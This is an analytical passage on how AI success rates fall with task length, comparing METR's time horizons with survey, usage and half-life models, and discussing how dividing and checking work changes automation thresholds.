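A length threshold is useful only if AI does clearly worse on longer tasks. METR's success curve falls steeply with length, and every coverage figure so far has used a slope close to METR's. Researchers who measured success on work from a wider range of occupations found a much gentler decline, and none in some kinds of work.

### Measuring steepness

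The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an 80% success rate means odds of 4. The natural logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, is 0 at a 50% success rate, 1.39 at 80% and −1.39 at 20%. On a logistic curve, the log-odds fall by the same amount, called the slope, every time the task gets ten times longer.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) reports that on METR's own tasks, the log-odds of success fall by an average of about 0.6 each time task length doubles. A tenfold increase in length is about 3.3 doublings, so it lowers the log-odds by about 2. An agent that completes half of its one-hour tasks would then complete about 12% of its ten-hour tasks.

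### What workers thought of AI's answers

Mertens and colleagues collected workers' estimates of task lengths, but their main aim was to measure how well AI does the assignments. They gave each of the 12,078 assignments to five of 41 language models released between June 2023 and August 2025. The models had to answer in at most 700 words. The worker who reported the assignment's length also rated the five answers from 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them. A 7 means a manager would accept the answer without edits as just good enough, an 8 means it matches an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better than that. The researchers collected 60,845 ratings.

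They were testing two pictures of progress. In the first, "crashing waves", the success curve is steep, so AI goes quickly from nearly always failing at tasks of a given length to nearly always succeeding. In "rising tides", the curve is much flatter and AI gradually improves at tasks of all lengths at once. The ratings supported rising tides. For answers rated 7 or higher, the fitted curve is

log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 · log₁₀(T)

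where T is the assignment's length in minutes. (The unit has to be minutes, because the curve then gives 60% at the median length of 2.75 hours, which matches the average success rate. If T were in hours, it would give 71%.) The slope of 0.27 is about a seventh of METR's. Starting from 60%, making an assignment ten times longer lowers the success rate by only about 6.6 percentage points.

| Quality required | Average success rate | Fitted log-odds | 50% horizon |
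|---|---|---|---|
| Good enough (7 or higher) | 60.0% | 1.02 − 0.27 · log₁₀(T) | about 100 hours |
| At least average (8 or higher) | 49.7% | 0.57 − 0.26 · log₁₀(T) | 2.6 hours |
| Better than average (9) | 27.0% | −0.52 − 0.21 · log₁₀(T) | 0.2 seconds |

The horizons in the last column follow from setting the log-odds to zero.

### What a flat curve does to a threshold

Requiring average quality instead of the bare minimum lowers the success rate by ten points, but it shortens the horizon from 100 hours to 2.6. Requiring higher reliability has an even larger effect. At minimal quality, the 80% horizon is the length at which

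1.02 − 0.27 · log₁₀(T) = 1.39

which gives T ≈ 0.04 minutes, or two and a half seconds. The same models therefore have a horizon of 100 hours at 50% reliability and of a few seconds at 80%. On METR's curve, these two horizons differ by a factor of four to six. Only about one assignment in a hundred took less than six minutes, so the 80% horizon is an extrapolation to a length that the survey barely touched.

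Ho (2025) calculates in *Where's my ten minute AGI?* that requiring 99% reliability on METR's curve shortens the horizon roughly a hundredfold. On the workers' curve, the same requirement would shorten the horizon by a factor of about 10¹⁷.

An automation threshold is just as unstable. Suppose a forecaster models the lengths of these assignments as a lognormal distribution with the survey's median and mean, and wants to know the 50% horizon at which AI would complete 80% of them. With METR's success curve at β = 1, the horizon is about 20 hours. With a slope of 0.27, it is about 190 working years. Mertens and colleagues also fitted a curve to only the best models of each period and got a slope of 0.31, which gives about 43 working years. The difference between slopes of 0.27 and 0.31 changes the threshold by more than 100 working years, and thresholds this long don't reflect how long the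 assignments take.

A flat curve also makes it matter much less whether the forecaster counts instances or hours. In the invented occupation used earlier, where 80% of instances took less than eight hours, counting hours instead of instances lowered an eight-hour agent's coverage from 72% to 29%. With the workers' curve and a lognormal distribution of lengths, the same change lowers coverage from about 60% to about 53%. The forecaster then mainly needs to know the average success rate and gains little from knowing the task lengths.

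Growth in the horizon can be misleading in the same way. For the best models of each period, the log-odds rose by 0.41 a year at every length. This is enough to raise a success rate from 50% to 60% in a year. But because the curve is so flat, the length at which AI reaches a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months:

0.411 / 0.308 ≈ 1.33 tenfold increases a year ≈ 4.4 doublings a year

METR's horizons have doubled about every 89 days since 2024, which is nearly the same pace. With METR's slope, that pace adds about 2.5 to the log-odds of success each year, enough to raise a success rate from 50% to 92%. A worker whose tasks followed the survey's curve would see only a modest improvement over the same year.

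Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the success rate at a fixed length. On tasks of an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Newer models did better than older ones by about the same amount at all lengths, while larger models did better than smaller ones mainly on short tasks. If the trend continues, the best models will complete the median assignment about 80% of the time at the end of 2026, and most assignments 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. The researchers consider this a fast scenario, because the growth in computing power may slow.

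### Whether the curve is really so flat

One reason Mertens and colleagues considered for the difference between their slope and METR's is that METR's tasks include some that take only seconds, which their survey lacks. But when they refitted METR's data without the shortest tasks, the slope hardly changed, from 1.08 to 0.99. Their 1.08 is about half of METR's own figure, probably because they fitted one curve to models of very different ability, which makes the decline look more gradual than it is for each model. If so, the gap between the two studies' slopes is closer to sevenfold than to the fourfold gap they discuss. Combining models doesn't explain why the survey's own curve is so flat, since the curves for individual models were mostly no steeper.

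Errors in the reported lengths would also flatten the curve. If some tasks recorded as ten hours really take two, ten-hour tasks will look easier than they are. The researchers simulated such errors and found that half of the lengths would have to be wrong by a factor of more than 5.5 to turn a slope of 1.08 into 0.27, which they consider implausible.

The reported lengths already include any real errors, but the simulation adds errors to them as if they were exact. The true lengths must vary less than the reported ones, so smaller errors than the simulation used are enough to hide a steep slope. Under the same assumptions about the shape of the errors, errors that are typically a factor of about 2.4 would be enough.

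In Anthropic's check against Jira tickets, only about 45% of the variation in the developers' estimates reflected real differences in length. If the survey's workers were equally accurate, the true slope would be about 0.27 / 0.45 = 0.6. Errors in length could therefore hide more than half of the decline, but the corrected slope would still be less than a third of METR's.

The ratings may also flatten the curve. An assignment that takes a person 25 hours might involve checking dozens of facts, and a worker who reads a 700-word answer to it can't repeat that work. Some mistakes would show up only when somebody used the answer, and long assignments offer more chances to make them. Mertens and colleagues think this kind of noise is unlikely to change their estimates much. But even random mistakes in the ratings would flatten the curve, and a tendency to miss errors in long assignments would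 flatten it further.

The choice of assignments matters too, because the researchers' filters removed work that needs files, software or other people. An assignment with 150 words of instructions and a 700-word answer can take a person three days, but it leaves out much of what makes three days of work difficult. (The word limit may have had the opposite effect, by making long assignments harder for the models. Most answers were well below it.)

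Some of the small remaining decline may not be due to length. Comparing only assignments from the same occupation lowers the slope from 0.27 to 0.17, so some of the decline comes from differences between occupations. The slope is 0.24 in the later part of the survey, where the researchers randomised the order of the answers.

### How the decline varies between kinds of work

The slope also differs between job families. In this table, a positive number means that success falls as assignments get longer.

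| Job family | Success rate | Slope per tenfold increase | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal care and service | 65.5% | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| Architecture and engineering | 55.1% | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Management | 56.0% | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Business and financial operations | 55.6% | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 0.14 | 0.07 |
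| Healthcare practitioners | 64.9% | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Legal | 49.8% | −0.07 | 0.20 |

In about half of the 22 job families, Mertens and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between length and success. Legal work had the lowest success rate, but longer legal assignments were no harder than short ones. The estimate for legal work is based on only 600 ratings, and a slope of 0.3 is within its margin of error. The nearly flat curve for healthcare practitioners is better evidence because it is based on 5,235 ratings.

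METR leaves a benchmark out of its main analysis if the slope is below 0.25 per doubling for more than half of the models, because it considers the link between human time and success too weak for a meaningful horizon. The survey's slope of 0.27 per tenfold increase is 0.08 per doubling, and even personal care and service reaches only 0.12. By METR's standard, the survey's assignments almost certainly have no meaningful time horizon.

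METR applied this rule to existing benchmarks in several fields. Science questions, competition maths and competitive programming had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, similar to METR's own tasks. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter. Most horizons were growing at comparable rates, but Tesla's self-driving system took about 20 months to double the distance or time it could go without a failure. For benchmarks that publish only one overall score, METR had to assume a slope of 0.6, so those horizons can't show whether length predicts failure.

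Video was the clearest case in which AI success hardly fell as the work got longer. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% of questions about videos lasting 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than about 1,000 minutes. METR suspected that long videos might contain more irrelevant footage, so it tested GPT-4o mini on a benchmark that records how much of each video is needed for the answer. Each time the relevant footage doubled, the success rate fell by less than one percentage point, and the true effect may have been zero. METR's explanation is that answering a question takes about as many steps for a long video as for a short one.

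People can skip through a video, so its running time isn't the time they need to answer a question about it. But in office work, too, the time a person needs may be a poor guide to how hard a task is for AI. Summarising a 200-page contract takes a person much longer than summarising a 20-page one, because people read slowly, but the two may be about equally easy for a model that can take in the whole contract.

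Prices also predict failure poorly. SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, and a job's price should roughly reflect the work it takes. METR found no significant correlation between a job's price range and whether OpenAI's o1 succeeded. This was a surprise, because the jobs seem similar to those in other software benchmarks where longer tasks are harder. METR advises against calculating a horizon in dollars. A forecaster who has invoices for a company's projects but no timesheets therefore can't safely use the amounts in place of hours.

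Even where length does predict failure, a horizon measured in one field can be useless in another. Ho cites a calculation by Tamay Besiroglu suggesting that the AI systems of the early 1990s would have had horizons of hours or days in chess, though the calculation relies on a speculative link between chess ratings and thinking time. Chess computers of that period could not do a day's work in an office.

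### Success rates when people choose the tasks

For its January 2026 report, which also gave the effective coverage figures, Anthropic compared Claude's success with task length in real use. It sampled a million conversations from its Claude.ai apps and a million records from its API, which companies use to build Claude into their own software. The sample is from November 2025, when most users had Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude judged whether each task had succeeded and estimated how long a person would have needed to do it.

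| | Claude.ai | API |
|---|---|---|
| Average time a person would need | 3.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Average success rate | 67% | 49% |
| Length at which success reaches 50% | about 19 hours | 3.5 hours |

METR's 50% horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about two hours. On the API, success fell from around 60% for tasks of less than an hour to around 45% for tasks of more than five hours. If tasks in the shorter group typically take half an hour, the slope is roughly 0.5 per tenfold increase in task length, about twice the survey's and a quarter of METR's. On Claude.ai, the decline was so slow that Anthropic had to extend its fitted line well past most of the data to reach 50%.

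Claude succeeded more often on Claude.ai than in companies' use of the API, even though the tasks on Claude.ai were longer. Anthropic explains that people in a conversation can split a task into steps and correct Claude along the way, while each API record in the sample is a single request and response. Some of those records come from the middle of a longer exchange, so a response that Claude classed as a failed five-hour task may have been an unfinished step.

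METR gives every model the same tasks, but Anthropic's data include only the tasks users choose to try. Suppose AI could complete 80 of 100 half-hour tasks and 30 of 100 ten-hour tasks. Trying a half-hour task takes little effort, so people skip only five, all of which would have failed. Explaining a ten-hour task takes longer, so they think harder about whether it will work and skip 40 of the 70 that would have failed. The recorded success rates would then be 84% (80 of 95) and 50% (30 of 60), a drop of 34 points instead of the real 50.

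This selection would make AI look better at all lengths, and it would make the curve look flatter if people are choosier about long tasks. Anthropic adds that a better model might not raise the curve, because people would bring it harder versions of the same tasks. In March, Anthropic (2026) reported that experienced users attempt higher-value tasks than newer users and get successful responses more often. Their success may come from better instructions or from a better sense of what Claude can do. In either case, a success rate from usage records partly reflects the users' skill.

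The curve for Claude.ai may also be a poor guide to work that people hand over completely. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) found that when people produced blog posts and articles, the median conversation in its chat and Cowork products had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session in Claude Code, its coding agent, had a single human prompt. A 19-hour horizon that depends on frequent correction shows little about what the AI can do alone, and the people correcting it still spend time on the task.

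### Delegation that peaks at about twelve minutes

Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), in *The Delegation Divide*, found a different pattern. They had two Claude models rate all 18,796 O*NET task statements by how much of the work an AI agent could take over, from nothing to the whole task, and estimate how many minutes a competent person needs for one instance. The models gave 2.4% of the statements the top rating, meaning a person would only have to assign the task and accept the result. They judged that for 47.6%, an agent could do substantial parts, but a person would still have to do an essential step or correct the work.

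On the fitted curve, the chance of the top rating rises with task length up to about 11.8 minutes and then falls. The curve's coefficients are 0.87 on the natural logarithm of minutes and −0.18 on its square. Compared with the peak, the odds are about a third as high for a one-minute task, 60% as high for a one-hour task and a twelfth as high for an eight-hour task. Between one hour and ten hours, the log-odds fall by about 2.3, slightly more than on METR's curve.

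Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño suggest that very short tasks are often moments within physical work or conversations, which an agent can't do separately. Long tasks contain many steps, and a single step that needs a person, such as signing off on the result, rules out the top rating.

The curve reflects language models' estimates, because the same model call produced both the rating and the length. If Claude treats every long task as requiring judgement and sign-off, the curve will fall steeply whatever agents can do. People checked 300 of the ratings and largely agreed with them, but they didn't measure how long the tasks took. Each rating also covers a whole task statement, so the ratings don't show how often an agent would succeed at a particular instance. They are a useful warning that shortening a task might not make it easier to hand over, since a one-minute task may be inseparable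 from the work around it.

### METR's tasks, survey assignments and real jobs

The slopes differ so much that, for the same success rate on one-hour tasks, the expected success rate on ten-hour tasks varies widely depending on which slope is used. The table includes a slope calculated from OpenAI's success rates on its own research tasks of two to four hours and four to eight hours.

| Work | Slope per tenfold increase | Success at ten hours, if it is 50% at one hour |
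|---|---|---|
| METR's own tasks | about 2 | 12% |
| OpenAI's research tasks | about 1.5 | 18% |
| Anthropic's API records | about 0.5 | 38% |
| Mertens and colleagues' assignments | 0.27 | 43% |

OpenAI's figures matter here because they come from real work in which agents use tools and must produce a working result. The slope is close to METR's, but it rests on only two points, and success varied much more between kinds of research than between the two task lengths.

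Differences in subject probably don't explain why METR's curve is steeper. Computer and mathematical work is the job family closest to METR's tasks, but its slope in the survey is 0.29, almost the same as the average. The steeper curve more likely comes from how the researchers set and judged the tasks. An agent on METR's suite has to do the work, and one bad decision can make the final program fail its tests, whereas a model in the survey has to write a convincing page, which a worker can accept despite minor flaws. Mertens and colleagues offer a related explanation, that METR's tasks are relatively deterministic while many of theirs have more than one acceptable answer.

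METR's definition of a task makes the decline in success steeper. Its tasks can't easily be split into independent pieces, so the long ones are long partly because each step depends on earlier ones. By contrast, a worker might well say that writing forty unrelated letters takes a week, and a model that writes good letters would then appear to succeed at a very long task. The curve that applies to a job would therefore depend largely on whether its long tasks consist of dependent steps or mostly of a lot of similar work.

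METR's curve is probably the better guide for a programmer who must deliver working software. The survey's curve is a closer match for someone who writes advice or short reports for a colleague, as long as the colleague checks the result about as carefully as the survey's workers did. Neither curve is safe to use for a whole occupation. METR expects benchmarks to be easier than real work in the same field, because tasks that are cheap to run and score are also easy to train on. It also expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

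Mertens and colleagues regard GDPval, which compares models' output with finished work by people in 44 US occupations, as the study closest to their own. Comparing output with finished work avoids some weaknesses of rating a short answer to an invented assignment. But measuring how success changes with task length also requires reliable human times for each task, and enough long tasks to show whether success falls.

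## Dividing long work into shorter tasks

METR's success curve describes long tasks whose steps depend on each other, whereas a worker might count a week spent on unrelated letters as one long task. Someone has to decide where one task ends and the next begins before a forecaster can use either kind of curve.

### What counts as one task

METR counts work as one task only if it can't be trivially split into independent pieces, so 1,000 one-hour maths problems don't make a 1,000-hour task. The practical test is whether many people, or many copies of an AI, could do the work in parallel. By that test, searching a 10-million-word text for a few hidden sentences is also a short task, because a thousand searchers could take 10,000 words each.

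Plenty of work can be only partly divided. A year's bookkeeping takes one person up to 2,000 hours, but most of it can be split into short tasks. One bookkeeper can enter January's invoices while another enters February's, provided they agree on how to classify a laptop or a client lunch. Some tasks are harder to split, such as tracing a December mismatch between the ledger and the bank statement to a mistake made in March. The year's work therefore consists of thousands of tasks that take a few minutes each and perhaps a dozen that take hours or days.

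Whether teaching a course can be divided into shorter tasks depends on how the teacher does it. Once the syllabus is fixed, different people can write the lectures. But a teacher who notices in week three that half the class hasn't understood probability has to change weeks four to ten, so that course is much closer to one task lasting a term. A single task description in O*NET could cover both ways of teaching.

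Debugging a large system, METR's example of a long task, can only partly be divided into shorter tasks. Several people can test different possible causes at once, but whoever makes a later fix needs to know about the earlier ones.

I would count two pieces of work as one task only if the later piece needs the specific results of the earlier one. A strict reading of METR's rule might make a surgeon's whole career one task of 60,000 hours, because the thirtieth year draws on the previous 29. METR can't have intended that, since nobody assigns a career and it has no moment at which it succeeds or fails. What carries over from year to year is also mostly skill rather than unfinished work, and another surgeon with the same skill could take over immediately.

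A project is easier to split when less information has to pass between its parts. Two bookkeepers can divide their work with a page of rules, but someone who takes over a half-finished debugging job needs a record of everything the last person tried.

### Two opposite errors

Treating a project as one task when it splits cleanly into shorter ones overestimates the time horizon AI needs to automate it. If a month-long project of 167 hours consists of 21 independent pieces of about eight hours each, AI needs a horizon of roughly eight hours. The difference is 4.4 doublings, or about 13 months at the pace METR has measured since 2024.

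The opposite error is to take lengths from a list of short tasks when the links between them are the hard part. Suppose a conference organiser's job appears in a database as booking a venue, inviting speakers, setting the programme and arranging the catering, each of which takes two to six hours. When a speaker cancels, the programme changes, then the rooms, then the lunch order. An AI with a six-hour horizon might complete every item on the list and still schedule two talks in the same room. No line in the database covers keeping the parts consistent, so a threshold based on the list would be too low. (Software tickets invite the same error, because someone has usually divided the project before the tickets exist.)

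### Why failure compounds

The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, asked what it could mean for an agent to manage an 8-hour task but not a 16-hour one, when the longer task looks like two shorter ones in a row. His answer was that an agent might have the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counting in the minutes a person would need. If the failure rate is λ per minute, the agent gets through t minutes with probability e^(−λt). That probability reaches one half at H = ln 2 / λ, so the formula becomes

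p = 2^(−t/H)

H is the agent's half-life, by analogy with radioactive decay, and it equals the 50% horizon. Each additional half-life of task length halves the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

Ord models a task as many small steps, where one failed step ruins the whole task and the agent can't go back to repair it. In this model, the chance of success is the same whether the work is described as one 60-minute task, six 10-minute tasks in a row, or a 20-minute task followed by forty one-minute tasks.

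The model fitted METR's early 2025 data about as well as METR's logistic curve, although it has one parameter instead of two. It predicts an 80% horizon 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon, while METR measured 0.25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ord compared the curves informally and called for a statistical test. The model fitted the people METR timed less well. They succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours, which implies about 6% at 12 hours, but they were still above 20%. People may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, though Ord pointed out that pooling people of different ability could produce the same pattern.

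### A 40-hour project in five parts

An agent with an eight-hour half-life would complete a 40-hour project in one go with probability (1/2)^5, or about 3%, because the project is five half-lives long.

Now suppose a person divides the project into five eight-hour parts and checks each part before the AI begins the next. The AI succeeds at a part half the time, so each part takes two attempts on average and the whole project takes about ten. If each check takes an hour, the person spends 10 hours instead of 40, but if each check takes four hours, the person saves no time.

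All of the time saved comes from the checks. Without them, five parts all succeed only 3% of the time, and dividing the same work into five hundred parts doesn't help, because the success probabilities of the shorter parts multiply to the same 3%. With checks, a part that would take a person L hours and succeeds with probability p takes c/p hours of checking on average, where c is the length of one check in hours. Delegating saves time only if c is less than p · L, which is four hours here.

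The best number of parts depends on how checking time grows with the size of the part. One column of the table assumes that every check takes an hour. The other assumes that a check takes half an hour plus a sixteenth of the time a person would need to do the part, so checking an eight-hour part also takes an hour.

| Parts | Length of each | Success per attempt | Expected attempts | Checking, one hour each | Checking, longer for longer parts |
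|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 hours | 3% | 32 | 32 hours | 96 hours |
| 2 | 20 hours | 18% | 11.3 | 11 hours | 20 hours |
| 5 | 8 hours | 50% | 10 | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 10 | 4 hours | 71% | 14.1 | 14 hours | 11 hours |
| 40 | 1 hour | 92% | 43.6 | 44 hours | 25 hours |

Very small parts waste the checker's time. If each check takes an hour, checking forty one-hour parts takes more human time than doing the project by hand. Very large parts also waste the checker's time, because nearly every attempt fails. In both columns, parts of about one half-life are close to the best choice.

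Work that can be divided like this has no single automation threshold. Doubling an agent's half-life roughly halves the checking, so an agent with a 20-hour half-life would need about four one-hour checks for the same project. A forecaster has to decide how much supervision still counts as automation, and that determines the required horizon.

### Retries that fail together

The example assumes that retries are independent, that the checker never misses a mistake, and that dividing the project takes no time. If the checker accepts one in ten bad parts, about 9% of the accepted parts are bad, and all five are good 62% of the time. If planning the division and joining the results takes ten hours, total human time doubles to 20 hours.

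The assumption about retries is the least realistic. GPT-5, for example, always succeeded on about a third of METR's tasks near its horizon and always failed on another third. Suppose the five parts follow that pattern, and the agent succeeds half the time on the remaining third. The average success rate is still 50%, but retrying won't finish a part that always fails, so the person eventually has to spend eight hours doing it.

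With one-hour checks, the best policy is to give up after two failed attempts. The expected human time for each kind of part is then:

always succeeds: 1 hour
inconsistent: 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 8 = 3.5 hours
always fails: 2 + 8 = 10 hours

The parts take 4.8 hours each on average, so all five take about 24 hours. The saving falls from 30 hours to 16, although the agent's average success rate hasn't changed. A person might recover some of the loss by rewriting the instructions for a failing part or dividing it differently.

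Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed METR's 228 tasks and found that the pattern extends beyond GPT-5 and beyond tasks near its horizon. When the same AI tried the same task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If length alone set the chance of success and the attempts were independent, the figure would have been about 60%. A horizon therefore makes retrying look more effective than it is.

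### Whether the failure rate stays constant

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which in terms of the half-life is

p = 2^(−(t/H)^k)

At k = 1 this is the earlier model. Below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on, and above 1 it rises. Hamilton's estimates were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. For the eight-hour agent, k has a large effect on the whole project and a smaller one on its parts:

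| Failure rate as the task goes on | k | Whole 40-hour project | One 4-hour part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | 0.6 | 16% | 63% |
| Stays constant | 1 | 3% | 71% |
| Rises | 2 | 1 in 34 million | 84% |

METR's logistic curve with β = 1 gives the whole project a 17% chance of success, almost the same as the falling failure rate does. If the failure rate does fall within a task, dividing a project without checks lowers the chance of success, because each new start goes back to the riskiest stage. The chance that five fresh eight-hour attempts all succeed is 3%, compared with 16% for one continuous attempt.

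Zhao (2026) argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR's curve can't show whether the failure rate falls as an agent works through a task. Suppose the failure rate is constant within each task but much higher in some tasks than in others. As length increases, agents soon fail almost all the tasks with high rates, so most successes come from tasks with low rates. The pooled success rate then declines slowly, just as it would if the failure rate fell within each task. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

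Repeated runs can help to separate the two explanations. If the failure rate is constant, a model is as likely to succeed in both of two runs at a task as it is to succeed once at a task twice as long. In METR's data, succeeding in both runs was more likely than that. For a typical frontier model, Zhao estimates that it was about as likely as succeeding once at a task 1.3 to 1.4 times as long. This suggests that the failure rate rises within a task, as one would expect if mistakes accumulate.

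The evidence is fragile. It depends on assumptions, including that the mix of difficulties is the same at every task length. In METR's newer data, the result disappears for frontier models when Zhao uses only tasks with human baselines. Difficulty might also grow faster than human time from one task to the next, and Zhao says that only experiments that vary the length of the same task could show whether this is the case. AI assistants did much of the derivation and coding, although Zhao reports checking the results personally.

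For the five-part project, this dispute matters less than how much the outcomes of retries depend on each other. An eight-hour part succeeds half the time whatever k is, because eight hours is the agent's 50% horizon. The value of k matters much more to someone who wants to hand over all 40 hours at once.

### Linked tasks in economics

Economists who use O*NET have the opposite problem, since many of its task statements contain several kinds of work. Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, had a language model split all 19,281 statements into a total of 99,157 subtasks, three to six per statement, and assign each subtask a share of the task's time. Preparing a tax return, for example, involves collecting the client's documents, computing taxable income, entering the data, reviewing the return, talking to the client and authorising the submission.

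Dominski and colleagues then had models from three companies rate how much of each subtask AI could do, and averaged the ratings, weighted by time. Rating each task as a whole gave lower and coarser scores, which matched workers' reported use of AI slightly less well. Splitting tasks has a large effect on thresholds. Dividing an eight-hour task into five equal subtasks of 1.6 hours lowers the apparent threshold by 2.3 doublings.

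A time-weighted average is a fair measure only if the steps can be done independently. If AI does four of the six steps in a tax return and they take 70% of the time, the average counts the return as 70% done. But the average leaves out the extra work for a person who has to take over partway through, and a mistake in the taxable income makes the later steps wrong.

The economist Michael Kremer described this kind of production in 1993 with his O-ring model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one bad task can ruin the product. Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the example of a cook who gets most of a recipe right, which isn't good enough.

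Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add a worker with a fixed amount of time to spread over the tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better. In an invented example, a job has four tasks and the worker does each with quality 0.7, so output, the product of the task qualities, is 0.7⁴ = 0.24. If a machine does two of the tasks with quality 0.6, and the extra time raises the worker's quality on the other two to 0.85, output rises to 0.6² × 0.85² = 0.26, even though the machine is worse than the worker at both tasks it took over.

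A forecaster who compares AI with people one task at a time would miss that gain. Gans and Goldfarb also conclude that firms may need to automate several tasks together for automation to be profitable. They find that measures that add up exposure task by task overstate how many workers AI will displace, because the remaining tasks become more valuable.

### One check for several steps

The half-life example put a check after every part. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, study when a firm should leave checks out. In their model, production is a fixed sequence of steps. AI can do several neighbouring steps in a row, which they call a chain, and a person instructs the AI and checks only the final output. If an attempt takes t hours of human time and the steps succeed with probabilities q₁ to qₙ, the expected human time is

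t / (q₁ · q₂ · … · qₙ)

Suppose a data scientist has AI fetch data, analyse it and draft a report, and spends half an hour instructing and checking the AI on each attempt. If the steps succeed 90%, 80% and 80% of the time, checking each one separately takes 0.56 + 0.63 + 0.63 ≈ 1.8 hours on average. Chaining all three and checking once at the end takes 0.5 / 0.576 ≈ 0.9 hours. If each step succeeds only half the time, separate checks take 3 hours and the chain takes 4. With three equally reliable steps, chaining saves time when each succeeds more than about 58% of the time.

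Demirer and colleagues assume that failures are independent and that difficulties add up along the chain, so their formula is the same as Ord's, with difficulty in place of hours. The relevant task length for a threshold is then the length of work between two human checks. If a firm wants to chain three two-hour steps without checks in between, the AI must handle roughly a six-hour task, even if O*NET lists three short ones.

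Chaining can also give AI a step that a person would do better, because removing that step from the middle of a chain would interrupt it and add another check. The order of the steps therefore matters as well as how many of them suit AI. A lecturer can hand over background reading, slides and examples to AI as one block of preparation. In tutoring, the same activities alternate with questions to the student, so each handover is small and needs its own check.

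In this model, the gains from better AI can come suddenly. One of the paper's examples combines a short expert step that is hard for AI with a long routine step that is easy for it. As an index of AI quality rises from 0.25 to 0.77, production cost falls only from 18 to about 12.5, because the firm uses AI only for the routine step. Above 0.77, it becomes cheaper to have AI do both steps in a row and a less skilled worker check the result, and the cost falls to 2 as the index reaches 1.

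The data agree with the model's main predictions. Demirer and colleagues combined O*NET tasks with ratings of AI exposure and Anthropic's usage records. The steps people hand to AI tend to be next to each other. People hand over fewer AI-suited steps in occupations where those steps are scattered, and they are more likely to hand over similar steps in occupations where they also hand over the neighbouring ones. But a GPT model supplied the order of the steps in each occupation, so these results depend on how well that order matches the way people work.

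### Porting Bun to Rust

In July 2026, AI agents ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the web browser, to the programming language Rust. The port came to 535,496 lines and took 11 days under one engineer's supervision. A person would need about 17,000 hours, or more than eight working years, to write that much code at about 31 lines an hour, the rate implied by the RE-Bench figures in Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast. Translating existing code is surely quicker, but even a tenth of that time is about a hundred times the 16-hour horizon at which METR's measurements become unreliable.

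A port is unusually easy to divide, so completing one doesn't imply that the agents had a horizon of thousands of hours. The old program already defines what every piece should do, and its files and functions give natural places to split it. Agents can translate many pieces at once without waiting for each other's decisions. Tests that run JavaScript programs work on both versions, and Rust's compiler rejects many kinds of mistakes before the program runs.

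Quick checking matters as much here as clean division. The port averaged about 2,000 lines an hour around the clock, far faster than anyone can read code carefully, so most of the review must have been automatic. In the 40-hour example, this is like cutting each check from an hour to a few seconds, which makes it practical to use very small parts and retry failed ones many times. Automatic checks can still miss faults that no test covers.

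Even a port has some work that can't be divided. Rust enforces rules about which part of a program owns each piece of data, and Bun's original language, Zig, doesn't, so someone has to choose ownership conventions before the agents start, or the agents will choose incompatible ones. Designing Bun was much harder to divide, because there was no finished program to compare each piece with, and a poor early decision about the structure could have spoiled months of later work without failing a test.

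## What experienced workers already know and what a task leaves unsaid

When agents ported Bun to Rust, they could consult the old program, but workers rarely get instructions that complete. Kwa and colleagues define context as information that experienced employees use but that isn't in the task description and that most outside experts don't have. They give the example of a maintainer who has looked after a program for years. She can guess the cause of a bug from earlier bugs, knows where in the code to look, and knows whether her organisation would prefer a quick patch now or a thorough repair later.

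METR's baseliners start with almost no context about the project. In its FAQ, METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelance contractor could finish in two hours. Anyone who compares METR's horizon with hours logged by people who know the project is therefore assuming that context doesn't affect how long a task takes.

### Newcomers on METR's own tickets

METR tested this on six tasks drawn from five recent issues in its own analysis code. The staff who maintain the code recorded how long each task took them, and METR then asked outside contractors to do the same work. Maintainers graded the results as they would a colleague's pull request: 1 for a fix they could merge as it stood, 0.75 for one with small blemishes, 0.25 for one that needed changes first, and 0 for one that was wrong. METR reports contractors' times for four of the six tasks.

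| Task | Staff | Contractor | Contractor's grade | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix an error about a missing folder | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1 | 16 |
| Change the weights in a statistical procedure | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 | 5.6 |
| One half of the divided issue | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 1 | 14 |
| Add simple comments to ten files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 | 19 |

The widely quoted finding that outsiders take 5 to 18 times as long as METR's staff is the range of these four ratios. None of the four tasks took staff more than 20 minutes. The lowest ratio comes from a contractor whose fix still needed changes, so the ratio would have been higher if the contractor had finished the job. The third contractor worked on a slightly different version of the task.

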